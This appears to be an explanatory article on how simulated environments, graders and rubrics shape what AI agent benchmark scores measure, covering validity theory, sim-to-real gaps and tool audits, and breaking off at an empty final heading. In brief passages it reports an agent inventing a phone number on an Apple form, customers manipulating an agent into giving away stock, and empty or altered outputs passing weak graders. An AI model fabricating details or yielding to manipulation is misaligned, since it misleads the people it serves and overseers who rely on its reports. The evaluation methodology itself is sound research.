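# How realistic test environments and grading rubrics determine what an AI agent's score measures

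## What an agent's score is supposed to tell us

An AI agent is an AI model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools. It might search a database, edit a file or send a message, then read the result and choose its next step. Companies usually want to test an agent before they rely on it. Mistakes with real customers cost money, so many tests run in a simulated environment with imitation tools and users and prepared files. A *grader*, which may be a program, another AI model or a person, decides whether each run passes. The agent's score is the share of runs that pass.

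Buyers, developers and regulators use an agent's score in a test environment, such as a simulated shop, to judge how well it would do real work. That judgment can be wrong if the environment differs from the real setting or if the grader misjudges what the agent did. Both problems can occur together and bias the score in opposite directions, and readers can't tell them apart from the score alone.

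### One run, from task to score

Suppose an online shop wants an agent to handle refund requests. (The shop and its numbers are invented.) The test builder makes a copy of the shop: a database of orders, a written policy that allows refunds within 30 days of delivery, a tool that looks up orders, a tool that issues refunds, and an AI model that plays the customer. These parts and the rules for how they change make up the *environment*. The *harness* is the software that gives the agent prompts and tools, sets its limits and runs the test.

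A run begins when the customer writes that her kettle arrived broken. The agent asks for the order number, looks up the order, sees that the courier delivered it twelve days ago, issues a refund of $40 and tells her the money is on its way. The *trajectory* is the ordered record of these messages, tool calls and tool results. The *final state* is what the run leaves behind, in this case one new refund entry in the database. The grader then applies a *rubric*, a written list of criteria with weights and a rule for combining them. A simple rubric might have three criteria (the refund is on the right order, the amount is correct, no other order has changed) and pass the run only if all three hold. The harness repeats this with a hundred different customers, some of whom want refunds that the policy forbids. If 65 runs pass, the score is 0.65.

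The rubric checks the database because an agent's own account of its work is poor evidence. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives the example of a flight-booking agent in its guidance on testing agents. The agent may announce a booking, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the environment's database. Checking the database can also give misleading results. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, examined τ-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated customers. Some of its airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should decline them. An agent that does nothing leaves the database in the same state as one that correctly declines. An agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent built on the model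 GPT-4o passed 35%.

A score can also be too low. Anthropic describes a run that failed the evaluation as written even though the agent had found a better solution for the user.

### Target, fidelity and observability

The *target* is the real-world performance that people want the score to indicate. For the shop, it might be the share of next year's refund requests that the agent would settle correctly. This definition commits the builder to choices about which customers to include, what period to cover, and what "correctly" means when a customer is partly right.

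*Fidelity* is how closely the environment behaves like the real setting in the respects that affect the target. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as requiring that the environment not only work, but work in a way that resembles the target setting. No copy is complete, so the definition covers only the respects that affect the target. If the agent only ever calls the shop's tools, the copy can leave out the shop's web pages without losing fidelity. But if the real refund tool sometimes times out and the copy never does, the test leaves out a difficulty that the agent will face in real use.

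*Observability* is how much of what happened the test records and shows the grader. (What the agent itself can see is a separate matter, the *agent's view*.) A grader that reads only the conversation cannot tell whether the agent issued a refund or only said it did. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) reports a comparison on criteria that required inspecting what the agent's tools had changed. A grader with access to the environment had an error rate of 13.6%, compared with 34.8% for the alternative. Even when it could open the files, the grader still had difficulty following a value from one to another.

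A rubric can also fail to check output that the grader has access to. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) audited APEX-SWE, a set of software-engineering tests. One task asks the agent to write a script that uploads a list of users to a storage service. Six checks confirm that the script runs and that a non-empty file lands in the right place, but none compares the file with the list. The file was available to the grader, so the fault lay in the rubric rather than in observability. Adding one check caught three altered scripts that had passed all six. The audit found that in 13 of the 25 public tasks of this type, a deliverable could alter the source data and still pass every check.

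### Validity belongs to the conclusion

People who write tests for humans have long worried about this as a question of *validity*. Samuel Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), held that validity is a property of the meaning attached to scores and the actions that follow from it, rather than of the test itself. He applied this to any summary of performance, including realistic simulations. He had written earlier, in *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use* (1990), that validity is also a matter of degree. So we can't judge whether a refund test is valid without specifying how its score will be interpreted and used. A score of 0.65 might be good evidence that this month's agent follows the written policy better than last month's, but poor evidence that it will settle 65% of real requests.

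Messick named two ways an interpretation can fail. A test may leave out part of what it is meant to measure, as the shop's test would if no imitation customer ever got angry or asked for half the money back. Or something irrelevant may affect the scores. They will be too low if, for example, the copy's refund tool requires an undocumented date format, and too high if every request that mentions a receipt happens to be legitimate. Messick thought lifelike simulations were especially prone to irrelevant influences because their rich context contains many clues, which test-takers use even when they are unrelated to the skill being tested. Adding realistic detail to an environment therefore does not automatically make its scores more trustworthy.

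In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013), Michael Kane proposes a more procedural approach, in which the tester writes out the argument that leads from the performance to the claim and then checks each step. Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, explain his scheme for simulated tests of doctors and nurses. The same difficulty arises there, because teachers use a trainee's performance on a simulator mainly to judge how the trainee would perform with patients.

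The argument has four inferences. *Scoring* goes from a run to a verdict, so a pass for the kettle run should mean that the agent actually settled the request. *Generalisation* goes from the observed runs to all the runs the test could have produced. With a hundred independent runs, a score of 0.65 has a standard error of about 0.05, so another hundred customers could easily have given 0.60 or 0.70. *Extrapolation* goes from performance in the imitation shop to performance in the real one. The *decision* goes from that performance to the conclusion that the agent should be given the refunds to handle. It depends on the kind of errors the agent makes as well as their rate. A shop might accept an agent that wrongly refuses one customer in five, if staff can reverse the refusals, but reject one that pays fraudsters half as often.

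In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) apply the scheme to machine-learning benchmarks and borrow Kane's comparison of the inferences to spans of a bridge. One failed inference can undermine the conclusion however sound the others are, so effort should go to the weakest. Their main case is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers long used to compare image-recognition models. When a team rebuilt the collection by the original procedure, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, but their ranking stayed the same. The original scores therefore supported conclusions about which model was better, but not about how often a model would label new pictures correctly.

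Evaluations of agents can have little evidence for the later steps of Kane's argument, even when they use his framework. *AgentStripes* (2026), a method for rating the maturity of AI agents, sets out its argument in Kane's four steps but provides evidence for only parts of the first two.

Zhu and colleagues apply the word "validity" to benchmarks themselves rather than to conclusions drawn from scores. They say a benchmark has *outcome validity* if it passes an agent exactly when the agent has succeeded at the task, and *task validity* if an agent succeeds at the task exactly when it has the capability that the benchmark targets. Of ten popular agent benchmarks, they found flaws in outcome validity in seven and flaws in task validity in seven. Freiesleben and Zezulka regard the two uses of the word as complementary, since one concerns what an instrument does and the other concerns what a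 reader may infer from it. For agent scores, it is safer to apply the word to conclusions, because different readers use the same score for different purposes.

### The grading gap and the environment gap

Part of this argument fits into one line of arithmetic. Let E be the agent's true success rate in the test environment, as a judge who saw everything and made no mistakes would count it. Let R be its true success rate in the real setting. Then

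score − R = (score − E) + (E − R)

The first bracket is the *grading gap*, which contains scoring errors, and the second is the *environment gap*, which contains failures of extrapolation. The equation is always true because it only subtracts E and adds it back. It is useful because it names E, which test reports seldom include. A builder must estimate E to learn whether the grading or the environment needs repair, though measuring the two gaps separately takes some extra work. A small number of runs adds chance variation on top of both gaps, which the figures below ignore.

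The line holds only if success is defined the same way throughout. If success on a forbidden request includes telling the customer why, the grader passed runs by the silent airline agent that had failed, and the error belongs to the grading gap. If success means only that no forbidden change goes through, the grader made no mistake, and the agent's silence would also count as success at a real airline. Both gaps are then zero on those requests, but the score accurately measures something no airline wants, and the arithmetic can't show that the definition was badly chosen.

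*The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure from robotics that is similar to the environment gap. It is performance in simulation minus performance in reality, on the same metric. The paper traces this gap to differences in what the agent observes, what it can do, how the environment responds and what counts as reward. Because both sides use the same metric, faults in that metric carry over into the difference, whereas E and R are true rates. Even a single difference between simulation and reality can have a large effect. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-5's error rate in calling tools rose from 13.5% to 28.5% when instructions changed from English to Chinese. Models often understood the request and picked the right tool, but filled in its fields in Chinese where the software expected English. A shop that tests in English and sells to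 Chinese speakers should expect a similar gap.

Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, combines errors differently. He gives each stage of a test (the tasks, the simulation, the judging) a validity between 0 and 1 and takes the product as an upper bound on the validity of the whole. Stages that lose 30%, 20% and 25% of the valid signal leave at most 42% of it. He presents this as a heuristic, not a theorem, and it has some force as a warning against trusting a chain of individually tolerable stages. But it can't show how far a given score is from the truth, or in which direction, because the product can only shrink, while an easy environment raises a score and a harsh grader lowers it.

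### How a grader's errors enter the score

Two numbers describe a grader that gives pass-or-fail verdicts. The *true pass rate*, s, is the share of real successes that it passes. The *false pass rate*, f, is the share of real failures that it passes. Over many runs,

score = E·s + (1 − E)·f

Suppose the refund agent truly succeeds in 60 of 100 test runs, so E = 0.60, and the grader has s = 0.95 and f = 0.20. The grader passes 57 of the 60 successes and 8 of the 40 failures, so the score is 0.65. In the real shop, where customers misremember order numbers and the refund tool times out, the agent succeeds 45% of the time. The score is 0.20 too high, with 0.05 coming from grading and 0.15 from the environment.

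The grading gap depends on the agent as well as on the grader. Subtracting E from the formula gives (1 − E)·f − E·(1 − s), which is the share of runs that failed but were passed, minus the share that succeeded but were rejected. A weaker agent fails more often, so the grader has more failures to pass by mistake. With this grader, an agent with E = 0.20 scores 0.35, an agent with E = 0.80 scores 0.80, and agents with a higher E score below their true rate. Agents still rank in the right order as long as s exceeds f and the grader treats every agent's runs alike, but the differences between them are multiplied by s − f, here 0.75, so true rates of 0.60 and 0.80 come out as 0.65 and 0.80.

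A builder who distrusts the 0.65 will probably tighten the rubric first, since it is the easiest part to change. The table compares results with E fixed at 0.60 and real success fixed at 0.45.

| Grader | s | f | Score | Grading gap | Environment gap | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.65 | +0.05 | +0.15 | +0.20 |
| Stricter rubric | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.59 | −0.01 | +0.15 | +0.14 |
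| Perfect | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 | +0.15 | +0.15 |
| Harsh | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.45 | −0.15 | +0.15 | 0.00 |

The stricter rubric removes three quarters of the false passes but still leaves an error of 0.14. Even a perfect grader leaves an error of 0.15, because better grading doesn't change the shop where the runs took place.

The harsh grader rejects a quarter of the agent's successes, yet the score exactly matches the real success rate. Someone who compared only those two numbers would conclude that the test was sound. Suppose the builder then makes the environment more realistic, adding forgetful customers and a refund tool that times out, until the agent's true success rate in the test falls to 0.45 and the environment gap disappears. The harsh grader still passes only three quarters of the successes, so the score drops to 0.34, which is 0.11 below the real success rate.

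## Deciding what the test must reproduce

Every feature a builder adds to the imitation shop takes work, and there is always another to add. The builder can decide where to stop by first writing down the claim the score should support.

Hua and colleagues recommend that benchmark developers state whether their claims are about the tested setting itself or a wider class of settings that it simplifies. One of their examples is SWE-bench, a set of real software issues. The agent works from a snapshot of the code, and the episode ends before code review and deployment. A high score supports a claim about fixing issues under those conditions, but a claim about shipping working software would require testing the later stages too.

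### How much realism each claim needs

Suppose the shop only wants to choose between agents A and B. With E and R as before, and "gap" short for the environment gap,

R_A − R_B = (E_A − E_B) − (gap_A − gap_B)

The copy can be much easier than the real shop and still rank the two agents correctly, as long as it is easier for both by about the same amount. The ranking is wrong when a feature missing from the copy would lower the leading agent's score more than the other's, and the difference is larger than its lead in the test.

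Predicting an agent's success rate is harder than ranking agents. The gap between the success rates in the test and in real use must be small, or the builder must have a good estimate of it, and how often each kind of case appears in the test matters more. If 5% of the imitation customers misremember their order number and 25% of the real ones do, the test may rank two agents correctly and still overstate how well both will do.

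An agent's average performance matters very little for ruling out a specific danger. Suppose the shop wants to know that the agent won't refund the same order twice. If the copy's refund tool always confirms clearly, the agent has little reason to repeat a refund, so a thousand clean runs are poor evidence about a shop where confirmations go missing. The builder has to create the conditions that could trigger the failure, and may reasonably make them far more common than in reality. Even then, clean runs only set an upper limit on the failure rate. If n independent runs produce no failure, the rate under those conditions is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence, so after 100 clean runs it could still be about 3%.

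### Four places where a copy can differ from the real setting

In symbols, the simulation gap that Liu and colleagues borrow from robotics is

G(π) = ψ_s(π) − ψ_r(π)

Here π is the agent's policy, which determines its next action from what it has seen so far, and ψ_s and ψ_r are the agent's performance in simulation and in reality. The gap depends on π as well as the environment, so two agents can have very different gaps in the same imitation shop. The four causes of the gap correspond to the observation, action, transition and reward parts of a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step.

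*Observation* covers everything the agent reads, including the customer's request, the descriptions of the tools and the results they return. The best-documented case is language. Luo, Kutralingam and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Execution*, tested tool calling with requests in Chinese, Hindi and Igbo, while the tools kept their English conventions. Liu and colleagues report these error rates from the study, in per cent:

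| Model | English | Chinese | Hindi | Igbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.5 | 28.5 | 25.5 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 5.5 | 46.5 | 36.0 | 32.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 18.0 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 14.0 | 47.5 | 37.5 | 31.0 |
| Granite 4.0-H-Small | 4.0 | 40.5 | 24.5 | 19.0 |

Qwen3-Next-80B's error rate rises more than eightfold from English to Chinese, far more steeply than GPT-5's. Qwen leads GPT-5 by 8 percentage points in English but trails it by 18 in Chinese. A shop that tested in English but served Chinese speakers would therefore pick the worse model, so leaving a feature of the real setting out of a test can change even how models rank. Every model made fewer errors in Igbo than in Chinese, although Igbo has far less text to train on, so the errors evidently don't depend only on how well a model knows a language.

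These figures describe particular models. In *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (2026), Chauhan, Butler and colleagues found that further training on examples of correct calls substantially reduced this kind of mismatch. A builder should therefore measure the effect on the agent under test instead of relying on these figures. The language of the tool descriptions can also matter. In *SEATauBench* (2026), agents completed an average of 68% of tasks at the first attempt with English descriptions, but 55% when the descriptions mixed five languages.

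*Action* covers what the agent can do, which for most agents means the tools it can call. A simplified copy of the shop might have one refund tool. The real shop might have two, because staff kept the old one for orders placed before a software change. Without the old tool, the test can't show whether the agent picks the right one. Real tools can also share a name. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) cites a fault report in which two servers registered tools under the same name and froze the software that ran the agent.

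*Transition* covers how the environment changes after an action and what it sends back. A real refund tool may time out before or after the money has gone. In *AGIBenchmark*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built this uncertainty into 12 kinds of task and ran 15 open-weight models on them. The first call that was supposed to change something returned an unclear status. The change had taken effect in one version of the environment but not in the other. Agents completed 67 of 180 runs when it had and 14 of 180 when it had not, compared with 70 of 180 with ordinary replies. In 235 of the 310 runs where the unclear reply occurred, the agent neither successfully checked the state nor successfully repeated the operation. A test needs both versions to show whether an agent handles unclear replies carefully, because an agent that simply assumes success will often be right when the change has taken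 effect.

*Reward* covers what counts as doing well. Liu and colleagues point out that tests tend to reward accuracy and ignore delays and fees, which matter in real use. The refund agent might settle every request correctly while making forty calls to a paid address-checking service. If ψ ignores fees, the gap won't include this cost, so the builder has to account for fees when defining the target.

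### How much each difference matters

Zhou and colleagues tried to measure the four kinds separately. They tested 21 models, most of them small, on 199 short tool-use tasks with 22 disturbances, each tied to a reported software fault or a published study. Disturbed observations lowered accuracy by less than 5%, disturbed transitions by roughly 30%, and disturbed rewards by roughly 40%. The reward disturbances were misleading names and descriptions that advertised a tool's cost or speed.

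*ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) appears to show the opposite. Across seven models, disturbed tool output and observations caused the most trouble. Part of the disagreement is probably about labels, because Zhou and colleagues put malformed tool results under transition, while Zheng and colleagues group tool output with observation. Zhou and colleagues also count typing errors and rephrased text as observation, but the language figures show that an observation change can do far more damage than a typing error. A builder can use the four headings as a checklist for finding differences, but not to predict which will be large.

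How much a disturbance affects the score also depends on how often it happens. Zhou and colleagues made the first tool call fail in every transition run, which is a sensible way to study failure but unrealistic for a shop. Suppose the real refund tool times out on one request in ten, and the agent settles 20% of those requests and 60% of the others. Its overall rate is then 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.56. Timeouts would then explain only 0.04 of the earlier example's environment gap of 0.15. The builder would have to look for other causes of the rest, perhaps the forgetful customers.

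### From invented replies to a live shop

Builders can choose from a range of environments, and a single test often mixes several.

| Environment | Main cost | Repeatability | Safety | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A language model writes the tool results | Model calls, with little code per tool | Low, unless the builder stores the replies | No outside effects | Reliable memory of past actions; the real tool's limits and faults |
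| Coded stand-ins | Programming every service | High | No outside effects | Any behaviour the programmers didn't think of |
| Working copies of real applications | Installing, filling and resetting the software | High while versions stay fixed | Effects stay inside the copy | The provider's own limits; activity by other users |
| Real tools with artificial data | Accounts, resets and upkeep | Moderate, because services change | Mistakes can reach outside services | Real customers and the history of real accounts |
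| Live deployment | Staff time and real losses | Low | Real people and money at risk | Control over which situations arise |

The easiest way to add a tool is to describe it in words and let a language model write a reply to each call. But those replies may be inconsistent. The model may confirm a $40 refund and later show the order as unpaid. Programmed stand-ins avoid this fault, though they can have others. In *The Tool Decathlon*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) treat both approaches as simulations. They grant that simulated tests are efficient and repeatable, but argue that such tests omit much of what makes real tools difficult.

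Toolathlon, a benchmark by Li and colleagues, has 108 tasks across 32 applications and 604 tools, and it mixes working copies with real services. Some tasks use the real Google Calendar or Notion. But a realistic Gmail inbox with hundreds of senders would require hundreds of Google accounts for every user of the benchmark, and someone would have to reset the inbox before each run. Li and colleagues therefore installed Poste.io, an open-source mail server, and used a script to fill it with messages. They also replaced Shopify, a commercial service, with WooCommerce, an open-source shop system. An agent that works well in the mail copy may still meet unfamiliar limits in Gmail, but the copy's inbox is realistically cluttered.

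That clutter takes a lot of work to make. Each task took a graduate student four to six hours to build, and each round of checking took about five more. For 108 tasks, that is roughly 430 to 650 hours of building and 540 hours per round of checks. Running all 108 tasks with Claude-4.5-Sonnet, ten at a time, took about 70 minutes. Resetting the environment gave each attempt the same starting conditions, but the agent's results still varied. It completed 51.9% of the tasks at least once in three attempts and 20.4% in all three.

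A programmed stand-in can be more realistic than real software because it can change while the agent is working, whereas a working copy of a shop stays the same if nobody else uses it. *VibeLifeBench* (Xiaohongshu Dots Studio and Evolvent AI, 2026) uses stand-ins in this way. Its 200 everyday tasks, such as planning a family trip or following a rental dispute, typically cover about a month of simulated time. A script drives 22 imitation services through 7,453 events. Most are messages, reports or reminders that prompt the agent to act. The other 1,483 happen without notifying the agent. For instance, a flight becomes delayed in the booking system, and the agent will only find out if it looks. Everything runs offline, and the script is the same in every run.

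The best of seven models, Claude Opus 5, averaged 32.5 out of 100. This total doesn't isolate the effect of the silent changes, because the models did about as badly on checks of record-keeping and safety. *AGIBenchmark* tested the effect of changing information more directly by having agents attempt each task twice, once with the final information from the start and once with an explicit correction along the way. Of 360 pairs of attempts, 52 succeeded only with the final information from the start, and 20 succeeded only with the correction. So changing information can lower success even when the agent is told about the change.

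### What a compute budget can remove

Builders often simplify an environment because the full version would take too long to run. *RSI-Forge* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) provides unusually direct evidence of what is lost when they do. The researchers used AI agents to turn published research papers into 210 tasks in 18 fields. In each task, an agent tries to improve a starting solution, and a program scores the result. The original research had to fit within a fixed computing budget.

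Experts with doctorates in the relevant fields reviewed 90 of the tasks. On a five-point scale, they gave an average of 4.81 for room to improve on the starting solution but 3.72 for faithfulness to the source paper. When they disagreed with AI judges about faithfulness, it was often over simplifications that made a task fit the budget. One task came from a study that matched recordings of brain activity to what people were seeing. The adapted version kept the broad question and the 50-way classification, but replaced the real recordings with small synthetic arrays and the original model of the brain data with a much simpler one. The expert gave it 2 for faithfulness, while the AI judges gave it an average of 4.5.

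Across all 90 tasks, the AI judges' faithfulness ratings averaged 4.22, half a point above the experts' average. The size of the difference is uncertain because only one expert reviewed each task, and the experts and judges had different information. Still, a builder would be unwise to let an AI model alone decide that a simplification is harmless. Much of the difficulty in the brain-recording task presumably came from the noisy recordings, and a judge can miss that if it looks mainly at whether the task is coherent and the scoring works.

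The simplifications limit what we can conclude from a good result. In 68 of Wang and colleagues' 120 test tasks, at least one model beat their reproduction of the paper's method, but they warn that this doesn't establish an advance on the original research problem. The four models ranked in the same order on 30 further tasks that a different AI model had built, which supports the ranking for tasks of this kind. These results don't show whether the order would be the same with the real recordings and a larger budget.

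### Testing in the real setting instead

If a good copy of the real setting is expensive and a cheap one leaves out the hard parts, the builder might do better not to build one. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue for more open-world evaluations, in which an agent attempts one or a few long tasks, usually in a real setting, and people study the record of what it did. They may also step in when an obstacle has nothing to do with the ability under test. Kapoor and colleagues think built environments can make scores too high or too low. Scores can be too high because developers train agents on tasks that closely resemble the test. They can be too low because an agent fails at a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated visitors, when the test was supposed to measure something else.

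They also argue that the real setting may eventually be cheaper to use as well as more valid, because as agents improve, a built environment has to become more elaborate to challenge them and close off more shortcuts. Their example is Project Vend, in which Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had Claude run a small office shop with real customers, stock and money. A simulation would have needed invented customers with plausible and changing demands, while the office already had people who wanted snacks. The shop made a weekly profit in its second phase. Customers also manipulated the agent into giving away stock, a weakness that a test with scripted, polite shoppers could easily have missed.

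Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent wrote and submitted the app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. The agent needed human help once, which it could have avoided. The run cost about $1,000, with $25 spent on building and submitting the app and the rest on checking whether Apple had replied. It would have been difficult to copy Apple's review process well enough to learn the same thing. The records also showed that the agent had invented a phone number for one of Apple's forms, which the researchers would have missed if they had checked only whether the app was published.

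The main objection to open-world tests is that they are hard to repeat, and Kapoor and colleagues accept much of it. With only a few runs, chance variation can be larger than the difference between two agents, so the test can't rank them reliably. The setting also changes between tests. Open-world tests also lose their cost advantage when they are repeated many times. At the same price per run, a hundred App Store runs would cost $100,000 and put a hundred test apps in Apple's review queue. The team stopped its two practice runs before submission to avoid burdening that queue. Toolathlon took many hundreds of hours to build, but running its 108 tasks again takes little more than an hour.

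Many tests are also safer to run in a copy. *Simulation-Maxxing* (Rajpal and Gupta, 2026) describes how the bank Nubank tries changes to its support agents on simulated customers and imitation tools before live experiments, where a bad change would affect real customers. Some tests should never run live. In VibeLifeBench, for example, a fake message can lead the agent to send a passport scan to a stranger, but no real person's scan is exposed.

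The two sides are partly defending different claims. One live success shows that an agent can do a task, and the App Store result gave Apple useful warning that automated submissions might arrive in large numbers. But one success is very weak evidence of how likely the next agent is to succeed. One run without harm is even weaker evidence that harm won't happen, because the dangerous situation may never have come up. Handling refunds is a routine job with simple tools and thousands of similar cases, so a test copy is relatively easy to build and repeated runs are valuable. A live trial makes more sense later, with a spending limit, to check the copy's predictions.

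### What the refund test must copy

Suppose the shop settles on this claim: under the current policy, the agent will correctly settle a stated share of next year's chat requests for refunds. Hua and colleagues have a rule for requirements that a score doesn't check. If the task materials or the benchmark's own claim include the requirement, the authors should add a check or report a narrower claim. Otherwise, the requirement lies outside the test's scope. The same rule works for features missing from an environment. For this claim, the copy needs:

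- Requests in realistic proportions, drawn from last year's chats. These should include the languages customers use, wrong order numbers, and requests that the policy forbids.
- Order records with their usual mess, such as split deliveries, missing delivery dates and two orders for the same kettle.
- The exact names, descriptions and field formats of the tools, including the old refund tool if the agent will have access to it.
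- Tool failures at roughly the rate in the shop's logs. Some timeouts should occur after the refund has gone through and others before.
- Changes during a conversation, for example when a courier corrects a delivery date or a member of staff refunds the same order.
- The agent's limits, such as a rule that staff must approve refunds above $200. The definition of success should also state how to count a request that the agent hands over to staff.

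Other parts of the shop can stay out, though most of these omissions come with a condition:

- No money has to move. A ledger entry and the right reply are enough, because the agent never sees the bank transfer itself.
- The copy can use different database software if the lookup tool returns the same fields, delays and errors.
- Names and addresses can be invented, provided they keep features that might confuse a tool, such as accents or Chinese characters.
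- Nobody has to wait three real days for a parcel. The clock can jump ahead if the records change as they would have done in the meantime.
- Fifty products can stand in for five thousand if the policy treats them alike. If opened cosmetics have their own refund rule, the copy needs some cosmetics.

A different claim would change the list. To choose between two agents, the shop could match proportions less closely, but it would still need to include every language in which one agent might do much worse than the other. To rule out double refunds after timeouts, it could leave out most of the variety, make the refund tool time out in every run, and keep an accurate ledger behind the tool. If 300 independent runs produced no double refund, the rate would be below about 1% of timeouts. If one request in ten timed out, there would be at most about one double refund per thousand requests.

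## Checking that simulated tools behave as described

After the builder adds the right tools to the simulated shop, someone has to check that they work, because a faulty tool can affect agents' scores. Suppose the refund tool replies "refund issued" but, because of a bug, records nothing for orders that came in two parcels. If the grader checks the ledger, agents that handled those orders correctly will fail. If the grader uses the tool's reply instead, they will pass even though no refund was recorded.

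Running the test again won't reveal a fault in a simulated tool. If the tool mishandles two-parcel orders and ten of the hundred customers have them, the same ten runs go wrong every time. Extra runs reduce the random variation in the average score but don't correct this error.

A tool fault can also affect some agents more than others. An earlier version of *HealthCraft* (2026), an environment for testing AI models on emergency medicine, had six infrastructure bugs. Three were on the tool side and mainly lowered the results of GPT-5.4, which followed the parameter names in the tool descriptions literally. Claude adapted to the error messages and lost less, which changed the models' ranking.

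### Auditing a tool against its description

Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, adapt a method from software engineering. They treat what a tool's interface advertises as a contract and check whether the code keeps to it. One of their cases is refuel_data, a tool in tau2-bench, the successor to τ-bench. It adds mobile data to a customer's phone line. The audit goes as follows:

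1. Read what the tool advertises. The description of refuel_data lists two checks: the line must be active, and the customer must own it.
2. Turn each statement into a condition that a program can test. A *precondition* must hold before the call and an *effect* must hold after it. Here, if the line is not active, the tool must return an error and change nothing. Each condition cites the text it came from.
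3. Start a fresh environment and photograph its state, which means saving a copy of all its records.
4. Call the tool with inputs that meet the preconditions, and again with inputs that break them. The checker found a customer with a suspended line and requested 40 GB for it.
5. Save the records again and compare. The line had gained 40 GB, the customer had a new bill for $80, and the tool had reported success.

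The code for the missing check was still in the file, but someone had turned it into a comment, so it never ran.

This fault affects a score only if an agent refuels a suspended line, and none of the benchmark's reference solutions does so. Bellibatlu and colleagues took the 1,120 tasks whose reference solution uses the tool and added two steps to each solution, suspending the line before the refuel and resuming it afterwards. The benchmark's grader gave all 1,120 sequences full marks. After a small repair to the tool, the grader failed all of them. The researchers designed every sequence to trigger the fault, so the result doesn't show how many tasks are affected in practice, and nobody knows how often agents refuel a suspended line. When an agent does, the grader gives credit for the forbidden refuel because it checks the data balance that the faulty tool has just written.

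### Six kinds of defect

The audit sorts defects into six classes. The examples from the refund shop are invented.

| Class | What the comparison shows | Example in the refund shop | Seen in a published benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom effect | The tool reports success, but the advertised change is missing | "Refund issued", with no ledger entry | Yes |
| Unenforced precondition | A call breaks a stated condition, but the tool gives no error or changes the records anyway | A refund on day 45 from a tool with a stated 30-day limit | Yes |
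| Ignored argument | Different values of an input that should matter leave identical records | Requests for $10 and $40 both refund $40 | Yes |
| Partial effect | Some advertised changes happen and others don't | The ledger changes, but the order still counts as unrefunded | Yes |
| Invariant break | A series of permitted calls breaks a rule that should always hold | Two partial refunds add up to more than the price | No |
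| Reset leak | The records after a reset differ from the original ones | One customer's refund is still there in the next run | No |

Resetting a database can lead a grader to score the wrong data even when the simulated tools work correctly. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes a benchmark whose scoring function resets the database to replay the reference solution, then never restores the agent's version. The first score is unaffected because it uses a record of the agent's database from before the reset. But the researchers' own harness scored each run separately after it had ended, so it read the reference solution's records instead of the agent's. A builder can avoid this by saving the final state once, as soon as the agent stops.

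### When a simplification is harmless

Every simulated tool simplifies the real one, so auditors need a rule for which differences count as defects. Bellibatlu and colleagues treat a simplification as harmless if and only if the interface discloses it to the agent. The test measures how the agent behaves, and the agent can act only on what it can read.

A note about a tool's missing behavior doesn't count as disclosure if the agent can't see it. In tau2-bench's simulated airline, the tool that cancels a reservation never makes the seats available again. The programmers knew this and wrote "Seats release not implemented!!!" in a log message, but agents don't see the log. A builder can fix such a mismatch by changing either the code or the description.

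Changing a tool's description takes less work than changing the tool, but it doesn't always make the task solvable. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026), an update of a 2024 test of office work, describes tasks in which the agent had to assign work to whoever had the fewest or most tasks. No agent could do this reliably, because the search tool returned at most five results and no other tool listed the staff. The benchmark's tool descriptions now state such limits, which is fairer to the agent but doesn't give it the names missing from the search results.

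Disclosing how a simulated tool differs from the real one doesn't make the test more realistic. If a shop's real refund tool also emails the customer and the simulated version is described as not doing so, the agent isn't misled, but the test still can't show whether it would send a second email that contradicts the first when using the real tool.

### A record that never changed

The most serious case in the audit comes from *MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025), which tests agents on 300 tasks in a simulated health-record system with 100 patients. Half the tasks require finding information, and the other half require an action, such as recording a blood pressure or ordering a test.

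The record server takes about 90 seconds to start, and any change to its data would have meant restarting it before the next task. Jiang and colleagues therefore sent it only requests to read data. When an agent sends a request to write data, the harness checks that the request is in a readable format, discards it, and replies that it was "accepted and executed successfully".

Their paper discloses this design, but nothing the agent reads mentions it. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that the grader relies on the same success message. It looks in the transcript for a request followed by that message, then checks the request's contents. For 90 of the 150 action tasks, it also consults the live records for other purposes, but it never looks for the new entry.

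Models' success rates on the action tasks ranged from 0% to 71.33%. These figures measure how often a model composed the right request, which is useful because choosing the right drug and dose is much of the work. But if success means that the patient's record changed, then E, the true success rate in the test environment, is zero on every task that needs a write, and any points scored on those tasks are grading gap. The design could also penalise caution. If an agent looks up its entry to check that it was saved, it will find nothing, and may then repeat the order or use up its eight rounds.

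*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark that shares two authors with MedAgentBench, uses the same server software but avoids the problem. Each task gets its own copy of the server, the agent's writes take effect, and grading programs query the server for the new prescription or referral. The best model completed 46% of the tasks. We can't tell from this how much real writes matter, because the tasks are also much longer, averaging 27 tool calls.

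### How far to trust an audit

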